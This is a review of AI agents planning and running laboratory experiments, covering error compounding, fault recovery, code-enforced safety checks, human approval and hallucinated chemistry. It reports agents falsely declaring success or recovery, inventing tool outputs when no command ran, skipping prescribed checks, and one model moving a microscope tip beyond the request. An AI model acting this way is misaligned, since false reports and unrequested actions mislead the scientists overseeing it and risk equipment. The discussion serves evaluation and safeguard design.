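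Even a consistent plan fails if the planner loses track of what each vessel contains. Its only record of the plate is usually its own earlier commands and the reports that came back. Vinay points out that when a conversation exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, the earliest part drops out and the model continues as if it had never existed. In systems with several agents, one agent may overwrite the shared memory, leaving the agents with different versions of events.

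A single interruption can make an agent's record of an experiment wrong for the rest of the protocol. If a robot delivers liquid to well 3 but stops before confirming the transfer, an agent that repeats the command will add a second portion, and the record will no longer match the plate. *Words to World* (2026) includes this problem in a simulated biology laboratory, where the model doesn't have access to the true contents of the vessels and has to judge them from camera views. After a partial or uncertain operation, the model has to gather fresh evidence before it tries again.

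Another approach is to keep the record outside the language model. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a Google system that maintains a digital twin of the workbench, meaning a software copy that records the position of each plate, the volume in each well and the number of pipette tips left. An agent can look up the current state and try commands on a virtual copy before the robot runs them. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, adds that the system must recheck the equipment and samples before it changes a plan. A digital twin protects against forgetting, but it is updated only from commands and sensor readings, so if a transfer falls short and no sensor detects it, the twin will show the wrong volume.

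### Does accuracy per step stay the same?

The simple model assumes that step 30 is no riskier than step 1. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each language model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word per turn. The language model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. A planner does similar bookkeeping when it tracks the volume in a well, but the task is otherwise unlike planning an experiment.

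All but the two smallest models in the main comparison were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Early mistakes left later totals wrong, but the models also made new mistakes more often as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues measured this by counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had.

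To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which suggests that length itself does some harm. When some of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 was lower still, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model continues the text it is given, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Much larger models stayed almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate.

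When the Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 did not depend on how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 additions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

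We should not expect a laboratory planner to come close to one error in 10,000, because in Sinha and colleagues' task every step is the same easy addition and the model has the correct plan in front of it throughout. They say that success on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their experiment with altered histories applies best to laboratory planning, because it shows that one mistake can make the next more likely, which the formula *p*ⁿ assumes doesn't happen. They also report this effect, called self-conditioning, in more realistic tests of agents, including web shopping and household tasks in a simulated environment.

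For models without extended reasoning, removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, while asking the models to check their own answers helped only partly. In a laboratory, however, the earlier turns may be the only record of what is in each well. A laboratory could safely clear an agent's history only if it kept that record somewhere else, which is another argument for a digital twin.

### What repeated feedback can repair

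A planner can get most operations right even when few of its plans are executable. Suppose a laboratory asks for plans of exactly 30 operations, and only 30% of the plans are executable. If mistakes are independent, the planner gets 96% of its operations right. If only 3% of the plans were executable, it would still get 89% right. With ten operations per plan, the same success rates would correspond to getting 89% and 70% of operations right.

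An agent that learns why its plan failed can revise the plan and try again. If each round repairs 30% of the remaining mistakes, five rounds repair 83% of them, slightly more than the share repaired by the checker that raised 30-step success from 21% to 74%. This assumes that further rounds can eventually repair every mistake, but some mistakes affect the whole plan. If the planner has put the dye series in a row of wells that another experiment needs, correcting one transfer creates a conflict with the next. The sensible response is to lay out the plate again and rewrite every step that refers to it.

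An agent that only patches individual steps can't fix a mistake that requires a new plan. Suppose one mistake in five is of this kind. Patching can then correct at most 80% of mistakes, however many rounds the agent gets, and a planner with 95% success per step will get through 30 steps without an uncorrected mistake at most 74% of the time. Instructing the agent to start again after repeated failures might help, since feedback on one faulty operation at a time gives it little reason to reconsider the rest of the plan. Enforced rules can also make a plan much more likely to be physically possible. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.6% physical compliance for a system with such rules, against 21.0% for a plain agent loop.

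### Length or difficulty?

A planner might succeed with most short protocols and hardly any long ones because its chance of success falls as *p*ⁿ, or because long protocols contain harder operations. A long synthesis needs more operations than a dye dilution, but it also involves chemistry that is easier to get wrong, more kinds of equipment and more coordination between them. A count of successful plans cannot separate the two explanations.

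The tests of AutoLabs don't separate the effect of a protocol's length from the effects of its other features. R&D World reports that the AutoLabs developers used five experiments of increasing complexity, from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis spread over several plates. The final version of AutoLabs always produced instructions that loaded onto the robot for the first four experiments, but occasionally had trouble with the fifth. The developers plausibly attributed this trouble to the use of several plates, but the fifth experiment differs from the first in many ways, and its length could also have contributed.

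More evidence comes from software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, which is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time should be about three times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it was four to six times as long, so success fell more gradually than a single constant risk would predict.

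Some later analyses concluded that the risk of failure declines as an agent gets further into a task, and Ord himself gave up the constant-risk model in 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curve cannot support this conclusion because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time in half of all tasks and 90% of the time in the other half. Agents would then complete 63% of ten-step tasks and 34% of 40-step tasks. A single constant rate that gave 63% at ten steps would give only 15% at 40. The agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on because most of the successes at 40 steps come from the easy tasks, but the risk per step never changes within any task.

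Zhao proves that the same curve could also come from tasks in which the risk rises with progress, so long as the tasks differ enough in difficulty. A fourfold or larger gap between the 80% and 50% lengths, like the one Kwa and colleagues measured, is therefore compatible with either constant or rising risk within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the risk is constant, an agent's chance of succeeding twice at a task equals its chance of succeeding once at a similar task twice as long, because both expose it to the same total risk. If the risk rises during a task, the longer task is harder than two separate runs. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data. For the five frontier models in an earlier release, the estimates that compared runs from different batches were evidence against a constant or falling risk. In a later release, the result depended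 on how METR had obtained the human times.

Those estimates rest on strong assumptions, including that short and long tasks have the same distribution of difficulty, apart from length. That assumption is in dispute for laboratory protocols. If long tasks consist of harder steps, the method can mistake this for risk that rises during the task. Zhao accepts that the result may arise because the time a human takes is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty, and concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

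Serial dilution would suit such an experiment because a researcher can lengthen it without making any step harder. A planner could write the twofold series for 6, 12, 24 and 48 wells, many times at each length. If independent mistakes at a constant rate were the only problem, the success rate at 12 wells would be the square of the rate at 6. A lower rate would mean that accuracy per step falls as the protocol gets longer, even when the steps are identical, as it did in the running-total task. A higher rate would suggest that the mistakes share a cause, such as a misread dilution ratio that ruins some plans completely but doesn't affect the others.

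## Does the planner notice when an experiment goes wrong?

A mistake in one step does less damage if the planner catches it before other steps depend on it. An agent can catch such mistakes because it reads the result of each action before choosing the next, but it has to interpret the result correctly and act on it.

### Four stages of recovery

To recover from a fault, an agent has to observe the state of the experiment, notice that it differs from what was expected, find the cause, and change the part of the plan that the cause affects. It can succeed at any of these steps and still fail at the next.

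Suppose an air bubble enters the pipette tip during the blue-dye dilution, so that the transfer from well 2 to well 3 carries 50 microlitres instead of 100. Every other transfer is normal. Wells 4 to 6 then give two-thirds of their expected readings. They would give the same readings if the robot had instead put 200 microlitres of water in well 3 at the start. Only the readings from wells 2 and 3 differ between the two errors, because the errors leave different depths of liquid in those wells.

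| Reading, as a share of the expected one | Short transfer into well 3 | Double water in well 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Well 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Well 2 | 150% | 100% |
| Well 3 | 33% | 133% |
| Wells 4 to 6 | 67% | 67% |

An agent that never asks for a reading fails at the first stage. An agent fails at the second stage if it looks only at wells 4 to 6, sees that each reading is half the previous one, and reports a normal series. If it notices the weak wells but blames weak dye, it fails at the third stage, since weak dye would also have lowered the reading in well 1. Even an agent that correctly blames the bubble can fail at the fourth stage by adding another 50 microlitres to well 3, whose contents have changed since the bubble occurred. The right repair is to take a fresh tip and remake the series in clean wells, starting from well 2, whose contents are still at the correct strength.

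### Evidence that agents gather and don't use

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested how agents handle the results of their own experiments. They built tasks in eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent receives a simulated solution of unknown metal ions and can add reagents, run flame tests, heat the sample or spin it in a centrifuge. The sample is limited, so a wasted test leaves less for later ones. The hardest version has 15 or more candidate ions. Other tasks include running an atomic force microscope and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

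GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B each ran in two kinds of agent loop, for more than 25,000 runs in all. The agents did well on known procedures with clear guidance. On the hardest versions of the ion and spectra tasks, even the best combination of model and loop scored below 60%.

To see how the agents reached their answers, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of transcripts as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and link dependent steps. The sample covered 619 tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, published in May 2026. In 68% of transcripts, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it, and in 53% it made a claim that it never tested. In 71%, it never updated a belief. In 26%, it revised a belief because a result refuted its hypothesis.

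Ríos-García and colleagues calculated the last figure over all transcripts, including any in which no result contradicted the agent, so it doesn't show that agents disregard three refutations in four. Science News misdescribes it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence. A transcript counts toward the 68% if the agent left even one result unused. Unused evidence was most common (82%) in the procedural tasks, where agents did best, and least common (60%) in the tasks that required testing hypotheses. Some of the unused results probably needed no response, such as confirmation that a routine step had worked.

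The labels look fairly sound. On 25 transcripts, the model's labels matched those of human annotators 95.7% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. The sample is small, though, and an expert had already revised the labelling instructions until the output matched the expert's own reading.

Ríos-García and colleagues also started agents with steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to raise success on procedural tasks. On the ion, spectra and synthesis-planning tasks, success rose only when the agent received nearly the whole run, which left it little to work out. They conclude that the models cause the failures and that better surrounding software won't fix them. In their statistical model, the choice of agent loop accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the language model's reasoning ability.

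But they compared only two loops, and neither made the agent keep a running account of its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a procedure that requires the agent to state how strongly it believes each hypothesis and to link every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. A comparison agent without this procedure tested a hypothesis, got evidence, and moved on to another hypothesis or test without stating how the evidence changed its belief in the first hypothesis. A record of these changes makes it much easier for a reviewer to find a result the agent ignored, but it can't ensure that the agent interprets the result correctly.

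Ignoring evidence is especially harmful when tests are scarce. *SMDD-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 502 drug-design tasks, such as altering a molecule to improve some properties while keeping others constant. For each task, a model could make 8 calls to a program that predicts how a molecule binds to a protein, and 15 to a program that predicts its behaviour in the body. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 40.2% of the tasks.

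Han and colleagues read the transcripts and saw agents test variants of structures that earlier results had ruled out, and sometimes propose a molecule again after it had failed. Each task allows eight binding predictions, so two such repeats use a quarter of them. The group gives examples of this behavior but doesn't report how often it occurred, so it isn't clear how many failures it explains.

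In a related failure, agents often thought of a molecule that would have passed but did not test it. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had always submitted the best molecule it mentioned, its success rate on the three molecule-design task types would have risen from 40.7% to 52.4%. The higher figure is optimistic because it relies on hindsight, and no chemist picks the best candidate every time. All the scores come from software predictions, so they measure how agents use feedback, not whether the molecules would work as drugs.

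### Noticing a fault without finding its cause

A scanning tunnelling microscope images single atoms by measuring a tiny current between the sample and a sharp metal tip. Before taking measurements, an operator often has to reshape the tip with voltage pulses or controlled contact with the sample. Nobody can know in advance whether a given pulse will sharpen or blunt the tip. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this task to agents that a human expert had trained on the instrument.

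Two runs succeeded with no human help after the opening prompt. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol began with a tip that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, and produced a clear image of the atoms in 71 minutes. When a scan showed a bump rising towards the tip, the model withdrew the tip. When it found debris in an area it had expected to be clean, it moved on with longer steps. In the second run, the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed, which the researchers disclosed in the prompt. Claude Opus 5 made shorter moves, checked the result of each and finished in 116 minutes. GPT-5.4 mini, given the same prompt, kept ordering moves of up to 3,000 motor steps and failed.

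The prompt had completed the third stage for the agent by disclosing the jam. Nobody had told the agent that was running when the motor first jammed. That agent noticed that something was wrong, guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the glue that held it, and ordered longer moves. Later it realised that it could not work out how far the tip had gone from the number of steps it had ordered. The operator then explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage. Even then, 6,000 ordered steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres, but the agent eventually finished the job.

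In another run, the researchers bent the tip on purpose without telling the agent. The agent claimed success too early, and the operator rejected the claim. The agent then noticed current spikes over a smooth part of the surface and suggested that the tip had a second point. After trying every method it had, it stopped without suspecting a bend. The operator took over and could not get a full image of the atoms either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the instrument's readings may not have been enough to identify the bend. If so, stopping was sensible even though the diagnosis was wrong.

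A third agent had a straight tip but found no clean area of the sample. It advised the researchers to replace or reshape the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, and the agent succeeded 29 minutes later after a single mild adjustment. The tip was probably already close to good enough, so the laboratory could have lost a usable tip by following the agent's advice. No software command could rotate the holder, and the agent's training had included no mention of rotating it.

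None of these faults occurred in more than three runs, which is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the cases agree with a more controlled result. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that agents can restore a system's normal behaviour without finding out what went wrong. In the dilution, the equivalent would be adding dye to wells 4 to 6 until their readings looked right. The agents had usually seen an observation that could distinguish between the possible causes. They could interpret it in isolation, and they could pick it out of the full record once someone told them what to expect from each cause, but they could not work out what to expect themselves.

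An agent with this weakness would have all the readings from the dilution but could not produce the table that explains them. A laboratory could supply that table by listing the common faults of each instrument and the readings each fault would cause. This should help with bubbles and jammed motors, but it would not help with a fault that nobody listed or with two faults that produce the same readings. The finding also comes from an artificial test environment, which cannot show how often agents fail this way in real biology.

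### From a correct reading to a correct action

An agent that understands a result must still act on it correctly. *Labference* (2026) tests this in a simulated laboratory, with separate scores for choosing an action, physically carrying it out and completing the task. In one task, a robot must load two equal tubes into opposite slots of a twelve-slot centrifuge. If the first tube was meant for slot 1 but settles in slot 2, the second tube must go in slot 8 instead of slot 7. A robot that keeps to its original plan will unbalance the centrifuge even if it handles both tubes perfectly.

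Results so far cover only an easier task, in which a sample sits on a scale and the robot has to add one of four weights to reach a target. With a reading of 130 grams and a target of 180, it should add the 50-gram weight. Two robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, each trained on 180 demonstrations. They chose the right weight in 20% and 18% of their 50 trials. Picking one of the four at random would succeed 25% of the time, so the models show no sign of using the reading. In one trial that needed 10 more grams, a model placed the 100-gram weight neatly on the scale.

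A system driven by a GPT model chose correctly in all ten trials and completed eight. It apparently failed the other two because it dropped weights. Ten trials under different conditions are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference in how often the systems chose correctly is large. The GPT system also needed about 30 minutes of computation for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulation pauses while the model computes, but a real reaction would keep heating.

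Besides its simulated biology laboratory, *Words to World* includes construction tasks in which LEGO bricks slip and fall. It covers ten cases for each of two systems and sorts the responses by how far the system got towards recovery.

| System | Recovered | Noticed the problem but did not fully repair it | Missed or misread the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 in Codex | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 5 | 4 | 2 |

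The second row adds up to 11, so at least one case seems to have been counted twice. The two rows cover too few cases to rank the systems, and the individual cases are more informative. GPT-6 retrieved a brick that had fallen off the platform, corrected the spacing and carried on. In another case, the structure drifted by about 21 millimetres, but GPT-6 dismissed this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. Claude Opus 5 put a displaced base brick back upside down and built further layers on it. It also declared one recovery successful when the supporting bricks were still about 70 millimetres out of place. A false report of recovery is particularly harmful because it gives a supervisor a reason to stop checking.

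Scores in the biology laboratory varied with the agent software used to run the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% in one agent program and 68% in another, and GPT-6 Astra scored 74% and 59%. Each system attempted only 10 to 30 cases per task, so chance explains part of these gaps. Still, the gaps are a reason to doubt that the 1.5% Ríos-García and colleagues attribute to the agent loop holds for agent software in general.

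### Checks enforced by software

Because an agent may miss faults, some developers put checks in ordinary code between the model and the instruments. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, whose agent calibrates detectors and processes their data at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

The facility reaches commercial language models through a gateway that can lose a tool call without reporting it. The models sometimes continued as if the tool had run. When a user asked them to compare two calibrations, they returned a table of measurements, file sizes and a verdict that the files were identical, although no command had run and the files did not exist. An agent that treats its own made-up results as observations can't begin to recover.

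APEXA's guard rejects a response that contains a tool call if no tool ran in that turn, and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing ran. As Tripathi and colleagues describe it, only an attempted call triggers the guard, so it might miss a result that the model invented without attempting a call. They don't report how many invented results the guard has caught or missed.

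They point out that a tool can run properly and still provide no new information. For example, a program that fits a crystal structure to data may report success but return roughly the value it started from. Similarly, the answers from the agents that tuned gas pulses in simulated film growth depended on the starting guess.

The same system can move motors, and five checks in code examine each motor command before it reaches the equipment, covering position limits, limit switches, and the move's size, speed and duration. The developers wrote 50 requests that should be refused, such as moves beyond the allowed range, and tested four models on them. When the safety rules were only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 trials led to an unsafe command, compared with none when the checks were in code.

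The zero is unsurprising because the checks target the same kinds of command that the test requests. The controller was also simulated, and the test did not measure how often the checks would block a legitimate move. The 15 failures are the more useful result. They came from all four models, so choosing a different model would not have removed the need for the checks.

Software can also control how much of the procedure the model sees. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested this on business procedures, in 15,475 trials with four open-weight models. The model received either the whole procedure in its prompt or one step at a time from a server, which waited for a report on each step before releasing the next. When the model had the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of correct answers in one domain, business verification, came from runs that skipped the prescribed checks, compared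 with 0% to 8% when it received single steps. An evaluation that scored only the answers would have counted all of these runs as successes.

Part of this improvement follows from the design, since the server withholds the next step until the model reports on the current one. The measure is also lenient, because a run counts as following the procedure if it calls at least half of the expected tools, in any order and whether or not it uses their results. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, giving steps one at a time lowered the scores of two of the three larger models, GLM 5 from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. With single steps, the smallest model reached a correct answer while following the procedure 6.5 percentage points more often, but the overall accuracy of the three larger models fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points.

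In a laboratory, single-step delivery also makes it harder for the agent to recover from a fault. An agent that sees only the instruction to move liquid from well 4 to well 5 cannot tell that the series should restart from well 2. Schabert and Peters found that accuracy fell under single-step delivery when procedures had branches that required looking ahead, and recovery from a fault is such a branch. A server could release single steps while the readings are normal and show the agent the whole protocol when a reading is wrong. That would keep most of the protection against skipped steps, but somebody would have to decide in advance which readings count as wrong.

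### Human approval during a run

Another safeguard is to make the agent ask a person before it acts, which works best against commands that are visibly wrong. GPT-4o lowered an atomic force microscope's tip when it was asked to change one software setting. A person who had to approve that movement would probably have refused. The agents on the tunnelling microscope also had to request permission at first, and gained more freedom as training went on. In a later trial run, the operator still had to correct an agent because it was changing a setting gradually, and the gradual change made each contact between tip and sample far longer than the agent had planned. A reviewer would need experience with the instrument to see the problem in that command.

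Someone who approves an action beforehand can't catch a fault that arises during it. The command to move 100 microlitres from well 2 to well 3 was correct, and a careful chemist would have approved it before the bubble formed. Someone has to review the readings afterwards to catch the bubble. The operator who rejected the agent's early claim of success with the bent tip was also judging a result.

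Frequent approval is also slow. The Opentrons dilution tutorial takes about half an hour and about 1,000 robot actions. Spending ten seconds approving each action would add 2 hours and 47 minutes, and after a few hundred near-identical transfers, a person would probably stop checking them carefully. Approving the whole program once is much faster, but a wrong volume in one line is easy to overlook. A sensible compromise is to require approval only for actions that could damage equipment or use up irreplaceable material.

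Cheng and colleagues used a stricter rule for one such action and removed the agent's control over the motor's voltage. This protected the motor, but it also prevented the agent from fixing a jam by raising the voltage, which is a common repair. With an approval step, the agent could have proposed the change and let the operator decide, though it would first have had to work out that the motor was jammed.

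The benefit of approval in laboratory runs remains largely unmeasured. Mandal and colleagues rejected it as too slow but did not time it. Cheng and colleagues recorded when people intervened but did not compare runs with and without approval. Their cases are better evidence for having the agent ask for help when it is stuck. The agent that found no clean area worked for 222 minutes before it stopped, and the operator then solved the problem by turning the sample holder.

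## What is hallucinated chemistry, and how can it be detected?

An agent can read its instruments correctly and still reach a false conclusion if it interprets the readings using invented chemical facts, such as a made-up absorption wavelength for the blue dye.

Hallucinated chemistry is a false chemical structure, reaction, property, source or result that the model states without support. Some definitions are looser, such as the one in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), which includes fluent text that is either inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence. That looser definition covers a correct guess made without evidence, and a false melting point copied from a faulty data sheet. The narrower definition excludes both. The melting point error needs to be corrected in the data sheet rather than in the model.

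### What the model invents

If a planner responds "I don't know" when asked for the melting point of salicylic acid, the white solid from which chemists make aspirin, it hasn't invented anything. If it uses the right molar mass, 138 grams per mole, but calculates that a tenth of a mole weighs 1.38 grams, it has made an arithmetic error that anyone can find by repeating the calculation. A proposal can also differ from the expected answer without being false, since chemists can often make the same compound in several ways.

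The table gives an example of each kind of hallucination.

| What is invented | Example | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The structure of a different acid, labelled as salicylic acid | Compare it with the structure on record for that name |
| Reaction or mechanism | Salicylic acid and table salt combine to give aspirin | Count the atoms (aspirin has two more carbons, and salt has none) |
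| Property or quantity | Salicylic acid melts at 214°C | Look it up or measure it (the true figure is about 159°C) |
| Source | A journal article that does not exist | Search for the article, then read it |
| Measured result | An 82% yield from a reaction that nobody ran | Look for the instrument's record |

The false melting point looks reasonable because it belongs to a closely related compound, 4-hydroxybenzoic acid. A false statement that a substance is harmless would also count as an invented property.

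A model can easily be wrong when it estimates a quantity that a program would calculate. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes a test by Reed on polar surface area, which software calculates by adding up the contributions of a molecule's polar atoms. The language model's root-mean-square error was 62.34, more than the entire polar surface area of salicylic acid (about 57.5). Augmenting the model's input and using automatic prompt optimisation reduced the error to 11.76.

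Invented sources are well documented outside chemistry. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Walters and Wilder found 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were entirely fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Both models are old, but a later check of papers accepted at three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 found nearly 300 with at least one hallucinated citation. A search quickly shows whether an article exists, but someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

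### Valid structures and correct ones

SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. Each letter stands for an atom, and most hydrogens are left out because the rest of the structure implies them. Parentheses enclose a branch, an equals sign marks a double bond, and lower-case letters are atoms in an aromatic ring, such as benzene. Two matching digits show which atoms join to close a ring.

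In C(C)(C)(C)(C)C, the first carbon has four branches in brackets and is also bonded to the carbon at the end, which makes five bonds. Carbon normally forms at most four, so chemistry software such as the free toolkit RDKit rejects the string. Deleting one branch gives the string for a real compound, 2,2-dimethylpropane.

The next two strings are both valid:

- Salicylic acid: OC(=O)c1ccccc1O
- 4-hydroxybenzoic acid: OC(=O)c1ccc(O)cc1

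The SMILES strings for salicylic acid, `OC(=O)c1ccccc1O`, and 4-hydroxybenzoic acid, `OC(=O)c1ccc(O)cc1`, both begin with an acid group attached to a ring of six carbons. In salicylic acid, the hydroxyl group is on the last ring carbon, which the digit 1 joins to the first, so the two groups are neighbours. In 4-hydroxybenzoic acid, the para isomer, they are on opposite sides of the ring. RDKit accepts both strings, and both molecules have the formula C₇H₆O₃. If a planner writes the second string when the scientist wanted the first, neither a validity check nor a comparison of formulas will reveal the mistake. Comparing the structure with the one on record for "salicylic acid" will reveal it, unless the planner has also changed the name to 4-hydroxybenzoic acid. In that case the name and structure agree, and only the scientist's original request shows that the compound is wrong.

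A check can detect only errors that conflict with the rules or data it uses. RDKit compares a structure with the rules of bonding, so it can find an impossible molecule but can't tell whether a possible one is the molecule the chemist wanted. Counting atoms shows that salt can't supply aspirin's extra carbons, but a balanced reaction may still not occur. Confirming that it does requires a reliable record of the reaction or an experiment.

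One molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, so comparing them letter by letter is unreliable. For example, NC(=O)c1cccnc1 and c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O both represent nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3. Software therefore converts each string to a standard form, called canonical SMILES, before comparing them.

Tests show that language models can write valid structures for the wrong molecules. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini produced valid structures from descriptions 91.6% of the time, but their similarity to the intended molecules was only 0.61 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to turn common names into SMILES, which chemists can do almost perfectly with a database. The models' accuracy ranged from 29.4% to 56.6%, although those that reason before answering scored about 90% on questions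 about compounds' properties. These tests had only 50 questions in all, but they suggest that a planner could describe a compound's behaviour correctly and then give the software the structure of a different compound.

ChemInsight also contains 203 harder questions, mostly in organic chemistry, with answers that a search engine can't supply. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.8%, compared with 36.3% for human experts. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the differences between models to their SMILES answers, which account for about 82% of the variation in total scores. That share is high partly because the total includes the points for those answers.

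### Why models make these errors

The most common explanation is that language models predict text, whereas chemistry software computes on a molecular graph, a record of every atom and the atoms it is bonded to. A SMILES string contains the same information, but the model has to infer it. In salicylic acid, the two ring carbons that carry the side groups are bonded to each other, but four other carbons separate them in the string.

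*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models recover the graph, using 5,111 questions whose answers software can check exactly. Depending on the question, the model has to count features such as rings, identify the atoms that form them, or produce a molecule that meets set conditions. The best of the 38 models tested, GPT-OSS 120B at its high reasoning setting, got 47.5% right. All 38 have openly available weights, so the result doesn't cover the leading commercial models.

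The ten best models all did worse with each kind of rewriting of a molecule's SMILES, even when only the number that marks a ring changed. This is prompt sensitivity in chemical notation, since a model that worked from the molecule's graph would do equally well with any SMILES for it. But the models did not rely only on familiar strings. GPT-OSS 120B scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on identifying the atoms, so it could usually locate what it had counted.

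Most wrong answers were also in the right format. For the top models, often 80–90% of responses were of the required type, such as a whole number or a valid SMILES, but far fewer were correct. Among models given extra training in chemistry, the best scored 8.7%, and most did worse than the general models they were built on.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models*, tested the explanation more directly by giving models the molecular graph in MoleCode, a notation that lists every atom and bond explicitly. With MoleCode instead of SMILES, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 58% to 90% at working out molecular formulas and from 58.8% to 95% at predicting reactions. The model was the same, so many of its earlier errors must have come from misreading the notation rather than from ignorance of chemistry. However, the group was testing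 its own notation, and a list of atoms makes it much easier to count them for a formula.

Models may also invent more about rare compounds because few documents describe them. Yan and colleagues used the number of times a molecule occurs in PubChem, a public database, as a rough measure of familiarity. With SMILES, accuracy fell from 42% on moderately familiar molecules to 20% on novel ones. With MoleCode, it stayed at about 76–80% regardless of familiarity. Rarity therefore seems to have lowered accuracy mainly by making the SMILES string harder to read. But most of these tasks gave the model the structure it needed. A planner can't read a rare compound's solubility off a graph, so the lack of documents may matter more when it has to recall such properties.

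Another explanation is that journals mostly publish reactions that worked, so models' training data contains few failures and they may predict a product where none would form. Ramos and colleagues cite the argument that chemists need to catalogue failed syntheses. This is a good argument for better records, but it isn't evidence that the missing failures cause hallucinations. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with failed reactions and one without, and compare how often each predicts a product for a reaction that doesn't occur.

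### Missing and impossible steps in reactions

*oMeBench* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) tests models on reaction mechanisms by giving them the starting materials, conditions and product and asking for the steps in between. For each step, the model must give the type and the SMILES of the intermediate, the molecule the step forms. It gets full credit only if both match the reference, and harder steps count for more. The test set has 196 reactions and 858 steps, and the current version includes models from 2026.

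| Model | Valid structures | Overall score | Easy reactions | Hard reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 3.9 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 23.6 | 42.5 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2% | 29.1 | 37.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 42.6 | 59.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.2% | 47.6 | 71.5 | 32.6 |

The scores are out of 100. Newer models are much better and write hardly any invalid structures, so a validity check finds few of their remaining errors.

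Xu and Zhang sort the errors into three classes. Errors of chemical knowledge include misreading the reaction conditions, showing an attack on the wrong atom and giving carbon five bonds. Procedural errors include choosing the wrong kind of mechanism and skipping steps. Errors of notation include SMILES strings that software can't read. In the one model whose errors they counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 35.4% of the errors were invalid or inconsistent structures and 20.8% were skipped steps. The mix has probably changed in newer models, which write fewer invalid structures.

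Models often reproduced mechanisms of two or three steps but frequently left out intermediates in mechanisms longer than five steps. As with long protocols, part of the cause may be harder steps, such as rearrangements of the carbon skeleton. A skipped step is hard to detect by checking structures one at a time, because every structure the model wrote may be valid. Comparing each structure with the next could reveal the gap, because too many bonds would have changed at once.

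Some of the marked errors may be sound chemistry. In one example, the model had to explain how a base turns a compound called a tosylhydrazone into vinylcyclopropane. The reference answer goes through an intermediate with a positively charged carbon. The model's intermediate had a negative charge, and the expert commentary called its answer a "nonphysical sequence of steps". But apart from a missing charge in the third step, the answer follows the Shapiro reaction, a textbook route from tosylhydrazones to such products with a strong base. The question specified only "base", which doesn't rule that route out. The answer is defensible, though it differs from the reference, and it gets little credit under the scoring.

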